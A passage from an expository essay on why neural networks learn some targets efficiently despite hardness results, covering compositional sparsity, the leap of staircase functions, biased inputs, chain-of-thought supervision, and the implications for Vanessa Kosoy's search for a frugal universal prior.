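One candidate is *compositional sparsity*, an idea from Tomaso Poggio and his collaborators. A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many functions, each with a constant number of inputs. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that deep networks succeed because practical targets have this property.

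The property does explain why a network of reasonable size can represent the target. Danhofer and colleagues quote a theorem on approximating such a function of d inputs to accuracy ε. By this theorem, a network with one hidden layer can need on the order of ε⁻ᵈ weights, while a deep network wired like the composition needs only on the order of d·ε⁻². For ten inputs and an accuracy of 0.1, that is ten billion weights for the shallow network and a thousand for the deep one.

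But compositional sparsity doesn't exclude the hard targets. Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function computable in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, because a polynomial-size circuit can compute it and each gate in the circuit reads only a few bits. This includes pseudorandom functions and the parity of 100 bits, which is a chain of 99 two-input exclusive-ors. The property excludes only functions that are too complex for any feasible network to compute. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity is necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning.

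We would also learn little by measuring whether practical targets are compositionally sparse, because the theorem already implies that every efficiently computable target is.

Hard targets are hard because the learner cannot observe the outputs of their parts. A part can be as simple as a function of two bits, and there are only 16 of those, so a few input-output examples determine which one it is. Danhofer and colleagues point out that a learner with a separate training set for every part could learn any efficiently computable function. Ordinary training data label only the final output, but practical targets may be easier because something in their data reveals the parts.

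### Targets that training can learn in stages

The label itself can reveal the parts one after another. Write bits as +1 and −1, and compare two targets that depend on the same three hidden bits out of d uniformly random ones:

f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

g = x₁x₂x₃

Both targets depend on three bits and contain the parity of those bits. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, note that regression on fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples for either. But f is much easier for gradient descent.

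To see why, consider a hidden unit that starts with small weights on all inputs. The average of f·x₁ is 1, so the gradient immediately increases the weight on x₁. The averages of f·x₂ and f·x₃ are both 0, so at first nothing distinguishes these bits from the irrelevant ones. Now suppose the unit depends on x₁ so strongly that it is active only when x₁ = 1. On those inputs f equals 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which correlates with x₂, so the gradient increases the weight on x₂. Once the unit is active only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, f equals 2 + x₃ on the active inputs, which correlates with x₃.

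With g, no single bit correlates with the label. Even if the unit depended on x₁, the label on its active inputs would be x₂x₃, which correlates with neither x₂ nor x₃. Training has to find all three bits together from very weak signals.

Any function of bits is a weighted sum of products like these. It has the *merged-staircase property* if its products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, generalised this to the *leap*. Each order has a largest number of new variables added by any one product, and the leap is the smallest such number over all orders. So f has leap 1 and g has leap 3.

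Abbe and colleagues conjecture that stochastic gradient descent with one fresh example per step needs about d^max(L−1, 1) steps to learn a function with leap L, up to logarithmic factors. Each step takes time proportional to d, so the total time is about d^max(L, 2). The last column of the table gives the number of steps for d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Target | Leap | Steps | d = 100 |
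|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | 100 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | d | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | 2 | d | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₁₀ | 5 | d⁴ | 10⁸ |
| x₁⋯x₁₀ | 10 | d⁹ | 10¹⁸ |

Adding the product of the first five bits to a parity of ten bits therefore makes it about ten billion times easier to learn, even though the new target is more complicated.

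Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on 100 input bits. The target was x₁ plus the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The network learned the four terms one after another, with a plateau in the error before each drop. The largest leap in this target is 5, whereas the parity of the 14 bits alone would have leap 14 and take about 10²⁶ steps by the same formula.

The formula remains a conjecture for standard training. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, the 2022 paper proves that the merged-staircase property is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to d, and sufficient for almost all choices of the coefficients. For larger leaps, the 2023 paper proves a version of the formula for some functions of Gaussian inputs, using networks trained one layer at a time. Both results cover only a single pass over the data. *Low-dimensional functions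 are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) cites later proofs that reusing examples can beat such rates when the inputs are Gaussian.

Unlike compositional sparsity, a low leap excludes parities of many bits. But it guarantees easy learning only when the number of relevant bits is small. Suppose the label is x₁ + … + xₙ plus a pseudorandom function with values +1 and −1. The leap is 1 because the single variables come first in the order and no later product adds a new one. A learner can easily find the sum, but what remains after subtracting it looks like coin flips. With ten relevant bits, a learner that has found them can still tabulate all 1,024 combinations, but with 100 there are too many to tabulate.

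The idea that practical targets have low leaps is mostly an assumption. Abbe and colleagues describe hierarchical structure in real data as "commonly conjectured", and their own experiments use artificial targets. The definition of leap also requires independent inputs, but neighbouring pixels or words are not independent.

### Inputs that give away the relevant bits

Even a pure parity becomes easy if its input bits are biased. Suppose each bit is +1 with probability 95%, so that its mean is 0.9, and the label is the product of ten hidden bits. For a hidden bit xᵢ, the factor xᵢ cancels in the product of xᵢ and the label, which leaves nine bits with an average of 0.9⁹. The covariance of xᵢ with the label is therefore

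0.9⁹ − 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.9⁹ × 0.19 ≈ 0.074.

The covariance with the label is 0 for every other bit. With 100 input bits, a few thousand examples are enough to tell the two groups of bits apart, but on fair bits all the covariances are 0. Label noise has little effect, since the nonzero covariance only shrinks to 0.059 if 10% of the labels are wrong.

The leap explains this as well. Let uᵢ = xᵢ − 0.9, so that each uᵢ has mean 0. For three bits,

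x₁x₂x₃ = 0.729 + 0.81(u₁ + u₂ + u₃) + 0.9(u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃) + u₁u₂u₃.

In terms of the centred bits, the parity has leap 1, because the bias has supplied all the lower steps of the staircase.

The right amount of bias depends on the size of the subset. For 100 hidden bits, the covariance is about 0.000006 when the mean is 0.9 and 0.007 when it is 0.99.

Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proposed a more general condition of this kind, *local correlation*. It applies to targets that are trees of logic gates, and requires each gate's output to correlate with the final label. A network can then learn the tree layer by layer, since each gate is detectable once the network has learned the gates below it. A parity satisfies the condition on biased bits but not on fair bits, where no gate below the top correlates with the label. Abbe and colleagues point out the limitation that the network's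 wiring has to match the circuit it is learning.

The idea that bias helps predates this work. *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008) studies functions of k hidden bits, for fixed k, when all input bits have the same bias. For all but finitely many biases (fair bits are one exception), some algorithm learns every such function in time polynomial in the number of input bits, with an exponent that doesn't depend on k. Cornacchia and colleagues prove a similar result for gradient descent. If the mean of each bit is shifted at random, a ReLU network with one hidden layer can learn any function of a few hidden bits from about d² examples.

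Cornacchia and colleagues also study Gaussian inputs in d dimensions with targets of the form ψ(w·x), where w is a hidden direction. Take ψ(t) = t³ − 3t. The average of t·ψ(t) is 0, so the target has no linear correlation with w·x, and training with fresh examples takes about d² steps. If the mean of w·x moves from 0 to μ, the average of t·ψ(t + μ) is 3μ², and the number of steps falls to about d. They prove that a random shift has this effect for every sufficiently regular ψ, and conclude that hard targets of this form are rare.

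This conclusion applies when ψ stays fixed as the number of inputs, n, grows. It doesn't extend to the periodic targets in the lattice proofs, whose frequency grows with n. Even for cos(2πt), the strongest linear signal any shift can produce is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, and it shrinks extremely fast as the frequency increases.

Since bias is a property of the inputs, people can sometimes choose it. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, study learners that train on one input distribution and predict on another. A well-chosen training distribution can make learning easier, though researchers usually treat such a mismatch as a problem. As in Malach, Kamath and colleagues' example, a learner can use biased inputs to find which bits a parity depends on, then predict the parity on fair inputs. *Limitations of Using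 Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that some classes are learnable from a suitable training distribution but not when the training and test distributions are the same.

Choosing the training distribution doesn't help with a pseudorandom function unless whoever designs the distribution already knows the key, because the function stays unpredictable even if the learner picks every input itself. Daniely and Vardi's theorem for independent biased bits also shows that bias doesn't make all one-hidden-layer networks easy to learn accurately.

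A different restriction is to require that an efficient program can generate the inputs. *Samplability Makes Learning Easier* (2026) argues that standard PAC learning is too demanding because it includes distributions that no efficient program can sample from. Samplability is a reasonable assumption about real data, but it does not exclude the hard cases in the proofs for parities, pseudorandom functions and lattices, because their inputs are fair bits, Gaussian vectors or ciphertexts, which are all easy to generate.

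Anyone with a dataset can check whether individual inputs correlate with the label. In real data many do. For example, fur-coloured patches correlate with the label "cat". But these correlations don't guarantee that the rest of the target can be learned efficiently, because it could include an added pseudorandom function.

### Data that include the intermediate steps

Some training data show the intermediate steps of a computation. For example, language models learn from text that includes worked solutions, in which a person or another model writes out these steps, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer.

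Parity shows how much this can help. Suppose each example lists the 100 input bits, now written as 0 and 1, followed by a running total for the hidden subset. The total starts at 0 and flips at position i if i is in the subset and the bit there is 1. For the input 10110 and the subset {1, 3, 4}, the totals are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last total is the parity.

When an input bit is 1, the total flips there exactly when that position belongs to the subset, so the learner can tell whether it does. With 20 examples, the chance that any of the 100 positions goes unchecked because its bit is always 0 is about one in 10,000. The learner can also tolerate errors in the totals. In ±1 notation, the average of the i-th input bit times the totals just before and after it is 1 if i is in the subset and 0 otherwise. If each total is independently wrong 10% of the time, this average is still at least 0.64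 for positions in the subset. A hundred rough statistical queries are therefore enough, compared with the 10²⁴ required when the learner sees only the final label.

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues turned this observation into a general theory in 2025. In their model, a fixed rule reads the sequence so far, appends one bit and repeats this T times, and the last bit is the answer. The rule might be a single threshold unit that reads the last d bits. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* summarises their proofs for this case. Learning is easy from full sequences, because every appended bit is a labelled example for the same halfspace. If the learner sees only the final answers, about d² examples contain enough information, but no efficient algorithm can learn from them if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

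This class can express much more than a single threshold unit. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* proves that one unit, applied repeatedly, can simulate any threshold circuit after a fixed re-encoding of the input. For a circuit with s gates and n inputs, the unit needs on the order of ns + s² weights and s² steps. With 100 inputs and 1,000 gates, that is about a million of each, up to constants. One unit can therefore run any polynomial-time program, including a pseudorandom function. So learning the class from final answers alone is hard if one-way functions exist, while learning it from complete sequences, which include the intermediate values, takes polynomial time.

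The paper also reports a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. A single repeated ReLU learned from the internal activations of a trained image network and then agreed with that network on about 99% of test images. But the original network had already learned the task from ordinary labels, and the test doesn't explain how it did that without such steps.

Real language models choose each word at random from a distribution, and *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) shows that the gap persists in that setting. If a logistic rule generates each bit at random, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn from complete sequences, but none can learn from final bits alone if learning parity with noise is hard. For sequences of d² steps, the number of examples needed differs by only a factor of about d, so most of the advantage is computational.

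Training on correct steps does not always make efficient learning possible. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* considers two sources that always reach the same answers by different steps. Each source is easy to learn from on its own. But if one source answers some questions and the other answers the rest, a predictor trained on the first source's steps is reliable only for the questions that source would have answered. If it is hard to learn which source answers which questions, no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing in the worst case, even when it is told which source produced each training example. The proof assumes either that lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, even with subexponential running time, or that local pseudorandom generators exist.

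A learner that can ask the sources for steps on questions of its choice avoids this problem. The number of worked solutions it needs from each source doesn't depend on the accuracy it aims for.

Worked steps can also interact badly with other aids. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) studies parities of k bits on biased inputs, where a one-layer transformer can find the hidden bits in one gradient step without worked steps. The same bias hurts a training method that relies on worked steps, and that method tolerates errors in only about one in k of its training sequences. By contrast, *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports experiments in which networks learned noisy parities from a curriculum of intermediate tasks, or from a single mixture of answers of different lengths.

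Worked steps are the easiest of the candidate properties to observe in real data. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* gives the examples of MathInstruct, which combines 13 sets of worked solutions, and NuminaMath-CoT, whose creators rewrote solutions from schools, olympiads and online forums in a uniform format. It is still an assumption that each step in such data is easy to predict from the previous ones, and the paper says only that people believe this. Worked steps also can't explain why networks learn to classify photographs, since those datasets contain only a label for each photograph.

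### Programs that training can reach gradually

Anyone who holds that training searches for short programs also has to explain which ones it can find. Zach Furman, who set out this hypothesis in *Deep learning as program synthesis* in January 2026, agrees in the comments on the essay that gradient descent can't find pseudorandom functions.

The essay suggests that the difference depends on how programs relate to each other. Two programs that share parts might lie close together in weight space, with a downhill path from the simpler one to the more complicated one. Gradient descent could then build a program piece by piece instead of searching through all programs of a given length. Targets with leap 1 behave like this, and Furman cites the leap as an example of early learning affecting what a network can learn next. With a parity, no simpler program along the way lowers the loss.

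Nobody has defined what "close" means for general programs in this hypothesis, and Furman calls the idea speculative and imprecise. Without a definition, we can't use the hypothesis to predict which targets training will find.

The evidence for a hierarchy of parts comes from inside trained networks. Olah and colleagues (2020) found one by tracing the connections in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. A unit that responds to dog heads receives strong input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and the units for cars receive input from those for wheels, windows and car bodies. Many categories share edge detectors.

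But a hierarchy in the finished network doesn't prove that the labels revealed each part in turn and so let training find it in stages. Someone could also build a hierarchical network for parity by setting its weights by hand. To test the explanation, researchers would have to record when each part forms during training and check whether it begins to correlate with the remaining error only after the parts it depends on have formed. Furman also notes that such clean results are rare, and that existing methods usually explain only a small portion of a large language model.

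## What do the results demand of an efficiently learnable prior?

Someone who trains a network can see whether it learns a task, but a theory of learning agents has to state in advance which hypotheses an agent can learn, and how fast. In Bayesian theories this depends on the *prior*, the probabilities the agent assigns to hypotheses before it sees any data. The agent doesn't know what its environment is like, so the prior should cover a great many hypotheses. But the hardness results limit how many of them an efficient agent can learn.

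### Kosoy's requirements

Vanessa Kosoy's *learning-theoretic agenda*, which she first described in 2018, aims to develop a general mathematical theory of agents that learn about the world and pursue goals, so that people can prove, under explicit assumptions, that an AI system will pursue the goals its users intend. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which no computer can run. AIXI gives each program a prior weight that halves with every additional bit of length, updates these weights on its observations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

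According to Kosoy, limiting the running time of the programs, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, typically gives agents that are computable but still intractable. For some other priors, such as a prior over *Markov decision processes* (MDPs) with few states, near-optimal behaviour takes only polynomial time. In an MDP, the agent sees the current state, and the next state depends only on that state and the agent's action. But these tractable priors usually don't favour simple hypotheses, and they can't describe a complicated world, since even 100 objects with ten possible states each have 10¹⁰⁰ joint states.

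Kosoy is looking for something in between, which she calls a *frugal universal prior*. It should have four properties:

- It gives higher probability to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
- It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world.
- For each hypothesis, a near-optimal policy is feasible to find, for instance in time polynomial in the length of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
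- If no action has irreversible consequences, some feasible algorithm learns with low *regret*, which is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the true environment from the start.

She thinks the fourth property is probably strictly stronger than the third. If one-way functions exist, this is true for prediction, because pseudorandom functions are easy to predict with the key but not from examples.

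Kosoy also wants guarantees for each environment, not just on average over the prior. An agent acts in only one environment, and good average performance doesn't ensure that it will succeed there.

She thinks it plausible that deep learning algorithms such as transformers already learn such a prior, so a theory of deep learning could be another way to find it. She gives that work lower priority because many academics already do it and breakthroughs might advance AI capabilities. In 2018 she noted that learning neural networks exactly is NP-complete in general, and said that a key challenge is to understand how practical training gets around this. The results on improper learning make that challenge harder.

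### A pseudorandom function under a simplicity prior

The hardness results limit the guarantees that any prior of this kind can have. The argument below is derived from the security of pseudorandom functions, not quoted from Kosoy's work.

Take a prior that gives weight 2^(−ℓ) to a program of ℓ bits, and admit only programs that run within some fixed polynomial time, so that every hypothesis is easy to evaluate. Code that computes a pseudorandom function f_s from its key and an input takes some number of bits c, whatever the key is. Writing an n-bit key into the program adds n bits. The prior weight of f_s is therefore about 2^(−(c+n)). (The program also has to specify n, which costs roughly 2·log₂ n bits.)

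Suppose an agent sees random inputs one at a time. For each input, it assigns a probability to every possible label and then sees the correct one. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the correct label, so the loss is 0 if that probability was 1 and 1 bit if it was 1/2.

The probabilities that the Bayesian predictor assigns to the correct labels multiply to at least the total prior weight of the programs that fit every label so far. One of these programs is f_s, so the product never falls below 2^(−(c+n)). The total loss is therefore at most about c + n bits, however many rounds there are. With 1,000 bits of code and a 128-bit key, this bound is 1,128 bits, or about 0.001 bits per round over a million rounds.

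No efficient predictor can come close to this. Any predictor loses at least 1 bit per round on average when the labels are truly random. A polynomial-time predictor that did noticeably better on f_s would break the pseudorandom function, so for nearly every key, an efficient predictor loses about a million bits or more over a million rounds.

Now suppose an efficient predictor's loss over T rounds were guaranteed to be at most ℓᵃ + T/2 for every program in the prior, where ℓ is the program's length in bits and a is a constant. The program for f_s has about c + n bits, so the predictor's loss would be less than three quarters of a bit per round once T exceeds 4(c + n)ᵃ. That takes only polynomially many rounds, so the predictor would break the pseudorandom function. Therefore, if one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor can have even this weak guarantee.

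The argument applies however the predictor works, so even a clever approximation of the Bayesian calculation doesn't help. Penalising slow programs doesn't help either. If a prior penalises a running time of t steps by log₂ t bits, the penalty for a function that takes a million steps is only about 20 bits. Kosoy points to related research that connects one-way functions with the hardness of time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a time limit.

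Replacing programs with small neural networks doesn't help either. A prior that covers one-hidden-layer ReLU networks and weights them by description length includes Li and colleagues' lattice-based networks. The only secret in these networks is a direction in n dimensions, which can be written at polynomial precision with a number of bits proportional to n·log n. If the lattice assumption holds, no efficient learner can match the Bayesian predictor on these networks with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels.

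### The average over the prior

The result is very different if we average the loss over the prior. There are 2ⁿ keys, and each has a weight of about 2^(−(c+n))/n², where the factor n² is the cost of specifying n. The whole family therefore has weight

w ≈ 2^(−c)/n².

An efficient predictor can treat the labels of these functions as coin flips. Averaged over the prior, its loss then exceeds the Bayesian predictor's by at most about w bits per round. For c = 100 and n = 128, w is about 5 × 10⁻³⁵, so the average excess loss would reach one bit only after about 2 × 10³⁴ rounds.

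The two conclusions differ because they use the prior weight differently. In a guarantee for every hypothesis, the weight of f_s determines only how much loss we allow before the predictor must have learned f_s. In an average, we multiply the loss on f_s by its weight, so a large loss on an improbable function adds little to the average.

Some average-case guarantees are still impossible, because c stays fixed as n grows and w therefore shrinks only polynomially. Suppose a learner could come within ε of the Bayesian predictor's average loss per round, for any ε, in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. If we set ε = w/2, then 1/ε is polynomial in n, and so is the learner's running time. Yet the learner would have to predict a noticeable fraction of the family. It couldn't compensate on the rest of the prior, because its average advantage over the Bayesian predictor there is less than one bit in total.

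An average-case guarantee is therefore possible only with a tolerance larger than the total weight of all hard families. That weight depends mainly on the shortest code for any of them, which in turn depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in cipher, c could be a few bits. Learning-with-rounding functions need only a weighted sum and a rounding step, so their code is short in any language with arithmetic. The prior's designer could choose a language in which known ciphers need long programs, but unrecognised hard functions might still have short ones.

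An average-case guarantee also doesn't provide what Kosoy wants, because it implies little about the one world in which the agent operates. Encrypted messages are common in that world, whatever weight a prior gives them.

### Restricting the hypotheses

Kosoy's main approach is to describe hypotheses in a language that can't express every program. She argues that limiting running time works badly because such limits are unrelated to how programs are built from parts. She wants a *frugal compositional language*, which would describe large models as combinations of small ones in a way that efficient algorithms can exploit.

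One candidate language, compositional polytope-MDPs, has one operation that places non-interacting processes side by side and another that arranges processes in a hierarchy of time scales. Computing the optimal policy takes time polynomial in the length of the description, which gives this language the third of the four properties. In 2023, regret bounds were still future work. Another candidate, *string machines*, builds automata from diagrams. The original framework had no general way to bound running time. *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (Cataltepe, 2024) develops a version intended to provide one.

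In a later review of her 2023 article, Kosoy called the search for such a language "still very much open". When she announced *Stringological sequence prediction I* in April 2026, she wrote that the agenda's models had until then been either simple toys or computationally infeasible, and presented the new work as the first major step towards models that are neither.

The new work is about predicting the next symbol of a deterministic sequence. It replaces program length with complexity measures for which an efficient predictor makes few mistakes on every sequence of low complexity. One measure in *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) is the size of the smallest *straight-line program*, a list of rules that each join shorter strings into a longer one. For example, starting from "ab", 30 rules that each double the previous string describe a sequence of more than two billion symbols.

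*Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) introduces a more expressive measure, *arithmetic repetition complexity*, which counts the equations needed to determine the sequence. An equation can specify one symbol, or equate the symbols at some evenly spaced positions with those at others. On a sequence of N symbols with complexity C, a polynomial-time predictor makes at most a constant times C·log N mistakes.

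*Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) gives a much faster predictor for a less expressive measure, based on interleaving strings. On highly structured sequences of length N, its running time is almost proportional to N and its memory grows only as a power of log N. Kosoy leaves open whether greater speed requires less expressive power.

Hidden parities are simple by the interleaving measure. Let the symbol at position t be the parity of a hidden subset of the binary digits of t. With three digits and a subset that contains the first and last, positions 0 to 7 give 01011010. This sequence interleaves 0011 with 1100. In turn, 0011 interleaves two copies of 01, and 1100 interleaves two copies of 10. For any number of digits and any hidden subset, each level has at most two different strings, so the complexity is at most 2 and the predictor makes few mistakes.

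This is consistent with the statistical-query bound, because that bound concerns random inputs. Here the positions come in order, and positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on each have a single 1 among their binary digits. The learner can tell from the symbols at those positions which digits belong to the subset, as if it had chosen the inputs itself. But a billion symbols cover only the first 30 digits, so they are not enough to learn a parity of 100 digits this way.

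Restricting the language means that some sequences with short programs must count as highly complex. For example, any efficient predictor mispredicts about half of the first N outputs of a pseudorandom function, f_s(0), f_s(1) and so on. If a complexity measure guarantees at most C·(log N)ᵇ mistakes on a sequence of complexity C, for some constant b, then C must be at least about N/(2(log N)ᵇ) for these outputs, which is nearly as large as for a random sequence.

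Whether real-world sequences are simple by such measures is an empirical question. Kosoy's post suggests that the measures might describe how deep learning generalises, a claim that researchers could in principle test.

According to the post, the results could also in principle be extended to random processes, but the hardness results limit what such an extension can cover. One example is a process that emits 1,000 fair bits, then the parity of a hidden subset of them, wrong 10% of the time, and then starts again. It needs only about 2,000 internal states to track its place in the block and the running parity. If learning parity with noise is hard, no efficient predictor can approach the ideal loss on the parity bits of every such process after a number of blocks polynomial in the number of states. An MDP with 2,000 states avoids this difficulty because the agent observes its state. A tractable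 language for random processes must therefore exclude some processes with relatively few hidden states.

### Richer feedback

Another option is to keep more hypotheses and give the learner more information, such as the intermediate steps of a computation or answers to its own queries. Kosoy proposes *metacognitive agents*, which can run programs of their choice and observe the outputs, so they can learn about computations as well as the outside world.

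She suggests starting from known algorithms that learn finite automata from two kinds of query. The learner can run the unknown automaton on an input, or propose a hypothesis and receive a counterexample if it is wrong. A learner that has to predict a series of outputs doesn't need a teacher to answer the second kind, because each wrong prediction is a counterexample.

These algorithms need a number of queries polynomial in the number of states. Kosoy would like the number of queries to depend instead on the length of the automaton's description in a compositional language, which can be far smaller than the number of states. But if the language has short descriptions of pseudorandom functions, no efficient learner can achieve this, because such functions stay unpredictable even when the learner chooses the inputs. To make them learnable, the extra feedback would have to reveal the key or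 the intermediate values, and an agent can't count on its environment to provide those.

### A benchmark that efficient predictors can meet

To avoid penalizing the agent for failing to predict a cipher, we have to compare it with predictors short enough for it to find, rather than with the Bayesian predictor. Asking it to match the best efficient predictor would be just as demanding, because f_s with its key written in is itself an efficient program.

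An agent can run every predictor of up to k bits and weight their predictions by past success. Its total loss is at most k + 1 bits more than the best predictor's. For k = 20, there are about two million predictors to run, but for k = 128 there are far too many. In 2018 Kosoy called such algorithms "weakly feasible", since their running time is polynomial in the number of hypotheses but exponential in the length of their descriptions. She aims for "strongly feasible" algorithms, which handle the full hypothesis space in polynomial time.

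Logical induction, a method by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, also uses a limited benchmark, requiring only that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits against its probabilities. Kosoy objects that its guarantees are purely asymptotic, with no useful rates of convergence, and that they concern beliefs rather than success in achieving goals.

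She has to change the benchmark for another reason. An agent may have to enter an n-bit password to earn a reward and start again after each wrong attempt. About n bits describe the password, but finding a 20-bit password takes about 500,000 attempts on average. More computation doesn't help, because a failed attempt reveals only that one password is wrong. Therefore, no agent can keep its regret polynomial in the length of the environment's description.

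Kosoy suggests treating the password as random rather than as something the agent should learn. She would do this by separating the structured information in a description from the random information and using this split in the regret bound.

For a pseudorandom function, the code would count as structure and the key as chance. This split makes the benchmark feasible only if the benchmark also limits computation. Even if "some function from this family, with a random key" counts as a single hypothesis, the ideal predictor for that hypothesis still infers the key from examples, which an efficient predictor can't do.

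A prior could also include hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. In *infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy helped develop, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent seeks good performance even under the worst distribution in the set. In the earlier example, where the label is the sum of the input bits plus a pseudorandom +1 or −1, the hypothesis "the label is within 1 of the sum" is easy to learn and leaves the pseudorandom sign unspecified.

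Kosoy cites a related result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. They showed that a version of Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, learns to predict a computable part of a sequence even when the whole sequence is uncomputable. But that method is uncomputable. Kosoy's 2023 article lists the computational complexity of infra-Bayesian learning as a question for further research, even in a simple setting where the agent repeatedly chooses between actions and its choices don't change the environment.
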